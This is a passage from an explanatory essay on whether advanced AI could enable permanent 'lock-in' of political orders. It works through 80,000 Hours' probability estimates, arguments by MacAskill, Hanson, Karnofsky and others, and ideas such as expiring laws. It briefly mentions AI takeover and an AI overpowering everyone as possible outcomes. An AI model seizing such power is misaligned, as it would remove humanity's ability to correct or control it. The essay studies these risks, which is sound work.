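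His estimates imply that a single world state has at most about a 20 per cent chance, because a quarter of such states would turn into long tyrannies and all long tyrannies together have a 5 per cent chance. Someone who accepts his 25 per cent but thinks unification has a 60 per cent chance would have to put the risk of a thousand-year tyranny at 15 per cent or more. So far countries have multiplied instead of merging. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now.

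80,000 Hours estimates the chance of permanent rule by multiplying three guesses. It gives a 25 per cent chance that future technology, particularly AI, will make permanent rule technically possible, a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group will then try it, and a 5 per cent chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The product is 0.3125 per cent, or 1 in 320, which 80,000 Hours rounds to 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. The table shows the results of other guesses.

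| Technology makes it possible | Somebody tries | They succeed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 25% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 100% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 25% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 100% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 25% | 22.5% |

Some of these changes are easy to defend. MacAskill reports that the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 90 per cent chance of AGI by 2100, though AGI might not be enough to make permanent rule possible. The 25 per cent chance that anybody would try also seems low, given how many rulers have clung to power with much worse tools. The chance of success is harder to argue about, because nobody has ever tried this with the technology in question. 80,000 Hours set it low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the small total doesn't justify complacency. The calculation also seems to leave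 out a government that entrenches itself in one large country without dominating the others, although 80,000 Hours lists this among the ways permanent rule could arise.

We can't tell from MacAskill's estimate how likely he thinks complete lock-in is. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be either worthless (0) or excellent (100), with even odds, which gives a variance of 2,500. If events before 2100 move the chance of an excellent future to either 79 or 21 per cent, the variance drops by a third, to about 1,660, although nothing has become permanent. The expected fall would also be a third if this century had a one in three chance of settling the matter completely and otherwise settled nothing. The estimate also covers good outcomes, as well as human extinction and AI takeover, though he attributes most of the fall to other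 causes.

The four figures average about 22 per cent if we count "more likely than not" as 50, but this average isn't the probability of any outcome because the figures concern different claims. The same person could accept all four. For example, she might think that a trillion-year order is feasible and that this century will settle a good deal, but that a totalitarian order is one of the less likely results. The figures also aren't independent. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, and he and the organisation both rely on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman for the argument that AI could preserve a regime's goals.

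### Is lock-in certain if we wait long enough?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also give a general argument that doesn't depend on an estimate for this century. If there are states of society that nobody can leave, and a fixed chance *p* of entering one each year, society's chance of staying out shrinks over time, just as a regime's chance of survival does under a constant yearly risk. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, society has a 90 per cent chance of staying out for a thousand years, a 37 per cent chance for ten thousand, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance for a hundred thousand. With a smaller *p*, the chance of staying out falls more slowly, but it still approaches zero as long as *p* is above zero.

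Karnofsky makes the same argument in terms of choices. A society that opposes lock-in can change its mind later, but if it favours lock-in for even a few years, it may never get a chance to reverse that choice. He adds that if digital people ran much faster than we do, they could go through a great deal of history before 2100.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if inescapable states exist. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they exist can't be more than 60 per cent confident of eventual lock-in, however long the period. Humanity might also die out first. If the yearly chance of extinction equalled the yearly chance of lock-in, the two would be equally likely to come first.

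The yearly chance of lock-in might also shrink. If it started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every century, society would have about an 82 per cent chance of never locking in. But the decline has to be fast enough. If the yearly chance halved only each time society's age doubled, every doubling would add as much risk as the one before, and lock-in would still be certain eventually. MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity relies on the same mathematics, so a free society could in principle escape lock-in this way.

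Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that if many stable states are within reach today and later become permanently very unlikely, society will by then have stabilised something about itself. For example, an open society that has made tyranny permanently impossible is locked in to that extent. So the argument points to some permanent feature, though it might be as modest as a ban on permanent rulers.

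Long-lived orders may also be hard to leave without being permanent. Suppose society has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of entering such an order, and the order, once established, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of collapsing. Over the long run, society would spend about 9 per cent of its time under such orders. If the yearly chance of collapse were one in a million, it would spend 99 per cent of its time under them. Each order would eventually collapse, but it would last a million years on average, so the people living under it would hardly notice that it wasn't permanent.

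### Competition and decay

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone will reach a permanent order in the way MacAskill expects. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of *What We Owe the Future* on the blog Overcoming Bias, he complains that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In the first, an immortal power with fixed values might take over the world and forbid change. In the second, many groups might compete until the most successful values became the most common, without anyone choosing them.

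Hanson thinks immortality is far from enough for a takeover. He points out that until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete constantly. Immortality doesn't keep values fixed either, since cities, clubs and nations can outlive all their members and still change what they stand for. He thinks MacAskill's account works only if one AI improves so fast that it overpowers everybody else, which he has argued for years is unlikely. He estimates that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

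The comparison with cities and nations isn't very strong, because their people die and their competitors force them to adapt. A world government staffed by machines might have neither problem. Hanson's comparison with software is better, because a stored program doesn't age but still becomes unreliable or useless as programmers keep modifying it and the systems around it change.

Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* applies this to politics. Life on Earth as a whole accumulates useful innovations, while each organism eventually decays and dies, and most species adapted to stable surroundings may slowly decay too. A world government would resemble a single organism with no others to replace it. It could try to prevent decay by resetting its machines and halting change around them, but nobody has shown that this would work for thousands of years, let alone millions.

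Karnofsky takes Hanson's point about competition seriously. He divides possible futures into those in which governments lock in whatever they like, those in which competition decides who fills the galaxy, and those that remain unpredictable. He thinks people might have to protect unpredictability by enforcing some diversity or even randomness. He also says most of his case for this being the most important century would hold without lock-in, because advanced AI could still end the period in which humans are the main force in world events, even if the world kept changing afterwards.

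But Hanson isn't confident that the world will stay divided. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says a world government seems pretty likely eventually, partly because people are so eager to decide their future together. He used to worry that it might decay, destroy civilisation or forbid the settlement of space, but now worries most about a competent one with bad goals. In Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that past governments may have left so much room for competition because they were weak. His scepticism is mostly about a sudden takeover by AI. Someone who shared his view of world government and accepted Caplan's 25 per cent could easily be more worried than Caplan is.

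### Would rivals or reflection prevent it?

Schliesser objects that the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on most of the great powers agreeing on a common institution. He finds it utopian to expect such agreement while climate change is putting them under growing stress. This is a good reason to think such an institution unlikely, but a single power might establish one without anyone's agreement if it became strong enough.

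Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that getting powerful actors to agree would be a much bigger obstacle than the cost. But they speculate that AI could make agreement easier, since countries that distrust each other could let AI systems enforce the deal. If so, rivalry would prevent lock-in only until the rivals learned to make binding deals.

Schliesser is more interested in what keeps values diverse. He notes that Machiavelli's Italy, like China in the time of its rival schools, was inventive, divided and often at war. He concludes that pluralism benefits from the absence of empire, but he doesn't think it requires constant war. Max Weber traced pluralism to the division of labour, and Plato to the variety of passions that democracy lets people indulge. Schliesser also denies that technology naturally makes values uniform, since writing hugely increased the number of ideas people could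 pass on. These examples suggest that a world with several independent powers would probably keep some variety, but not that there will always be several such powers.

Values might also converge without anyone enforcing them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that most people might reach fairly similar ideas of what is good if they thought about it for long enough. Who had won power would then matter much less, provided the winner was willing to reflect, which is a lot to assume. MacAskill points out that a dictator need never hear an opposing argument, and he expects people who fight their way to world power to be unusually likely to be narcissists or sadists. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has ever done much to change values.

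Even if a political order becomes permanent, it may not preserve today's values. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* gives the example of medieval peasants, who might be horrified by modern religious indifference and equality between the sexes. If values change as much again before anyone can make them permanent, people today might find the resulting order just as strange.

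### Who would want a permanent order?

Some rulers have wanted to live forever. 80,000 Hours recounts that several Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, some of which were probably poisonous. Kim Il Sung funded research into long life and received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions from the state budget on life extension efforts, which reportedly produced a yoghurt drink.

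MacAskill expects advanced AI to strengthen this motive. A ruler who could live indefinitely would have a selfish reason to secure his position far into the future, and very capable advisers to tell him how. Leaders might also want more stability to survive the turmoil that AGI could bring. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think rulers might have to restructure their governments to keep power for even a normal lifetime. Once they had set up constant checks on the machines that run the state, they might need little extra effort to keep power for another thousand years.

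Most elected governments don't want to keep everything as it is, because voters expect them to improve things. Karnofsky thinks this could change as possible improvements run out. A country that had cured its diseases and ended poverty might see more to lose than to gain from further change. It would also be rich enough to keep itself stable without giving up much else.

Many people who want to make something permanent would have good motives. Libertarians might want to rule out interference with personal freedom forever. Others might want to permanently ban a weapon that could destroy civilisation if used even once. People who have no idea what the future should look like could still want to guarantee their descendants the time and safety to work it out.

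The most awkward motive is to prevent a worse lock-in. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", since we may need to lock in some institutions and ideas now to stop anyone from locking in much more later. But if two rival governments each believe the other is about to make its rule permanent, both have a reason to act first, even if neither originally wanted a permanent order. With motives this common, 80,000 Hours' estimate of a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries looks even more like an underestimate, though many who tried would aim for something much milder than totalitarianism.

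### Orders that only votes or reflection can change

To build an order that only votes or moral reflection can change, founders would use many of the same tools as a tyrant, such as tested AI systems that stop coups, but they would leave the laws open to change.

The founders of an open order would have to decide whether voters may abolish voting. Suppose they may, and each election, held every four years, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a majority for ending elections for good. Democracy would then have about a 98 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but almost no chance of lasting a million. To keep the order open for that long, the founders would have to forbid some choices, as West Germany's Basic Law does. They would also have to define who counts as a voter. If companies or parents could design new citizens to favour one party, elections would continue but would no longer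 be a real source of change.

MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people debate what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible. He wants this period to include free speech and political experiments. He has also suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, because otherwise the values of whoever has the most children might prevail. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he argued against aiming for any specific utopia, because we don't yet know enough about what the best future would be.

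Hanson thinks that trying to prevent a permanent order this way could create one. An authority strong enough to hold back competition everywhere for centuries would be strong enough to impose its own values, and he says MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. He suspects that many people like such plans because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition. He has a point about the risk, since a body that can stop everyone else from seizing permanent power needs somebody to stop it too. Dividing its powers among several countries would help, but would also make it slower to act against a real threat.

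### Laws that expire

A less ambitious approach is to make big decisions temporary. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions end after a set period unless people renew them. The period could be 20 years, close to the 19 that Jefferson proposed. It could also depend on how much computing the world has done, so that a law doesn't become outdated long before it expires if AI brings a century of change in a few years. He thinks this suits questions that nobody yet knows how to answer well, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space.

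MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members first made interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. He says starting with interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Expiry dates don't restrain a ruler who controls the renewal. Hitler's Enabling Act was due to lapse after four years. By then the Reichstag contained only his supporters, who extended the act in 1937 and 1939, and he prolonged it himself in 1943. Intelsat's deadline was effective because its members were independent governments that could bargain over what came next. For a world government to stay temporary, its member countries would still have to be able to refuse renewal, which might be difficult if they had already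 handed over their armies.

MacAskill also wants to delay some decisions. For example, states could agree to limit claims on resources in space, with the limits taking effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments may find such a rule easier to accept while it does not yet restrict them. He says all these ideas need more research, and expects many to turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

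### What would change the estimates?

An estimate like Caplan's should rise if major powers merge or a treaty gives a world body its own armed forces. The last factor in 80,000 Hours' calculation should rise if the gap between the leading AI developer and everyone else grows, and fall if rivals keep catching up within months or if governments insist on keeping soldiers and officials who can refuse orders.

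Researchers could test whether permanent rule is technically possible by letting AI systems learn for years and regularly comparing their decisions with those of saved copies of the original systems. If the systems kept drifting despite every remedy, the case that institutions could last for a very long time would be much weaker. Researchers could also test whether reflection leads people to similar values by asking groups with very different beliefs to deliberate separately for a long time, then checking whether their conclusions converge. Agreement among volunteers would still be weak evidence of what a dictator would conclude.

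Dictatorships that adopt advanced AI will provide evidence too. Suppose fifty of them would normally each have a 2 per cent chance of falling in a given year. The chance that all fifty survive for ten years is then about 1 in 24,000, so their survival would be strong evidence that something had made them more secure. But those ten years would only show that the yearly risk was probably below about 0.6 per cent. For a dictatorship to have even odds of lasting a million years, that risk would have to be thousands of times lower.
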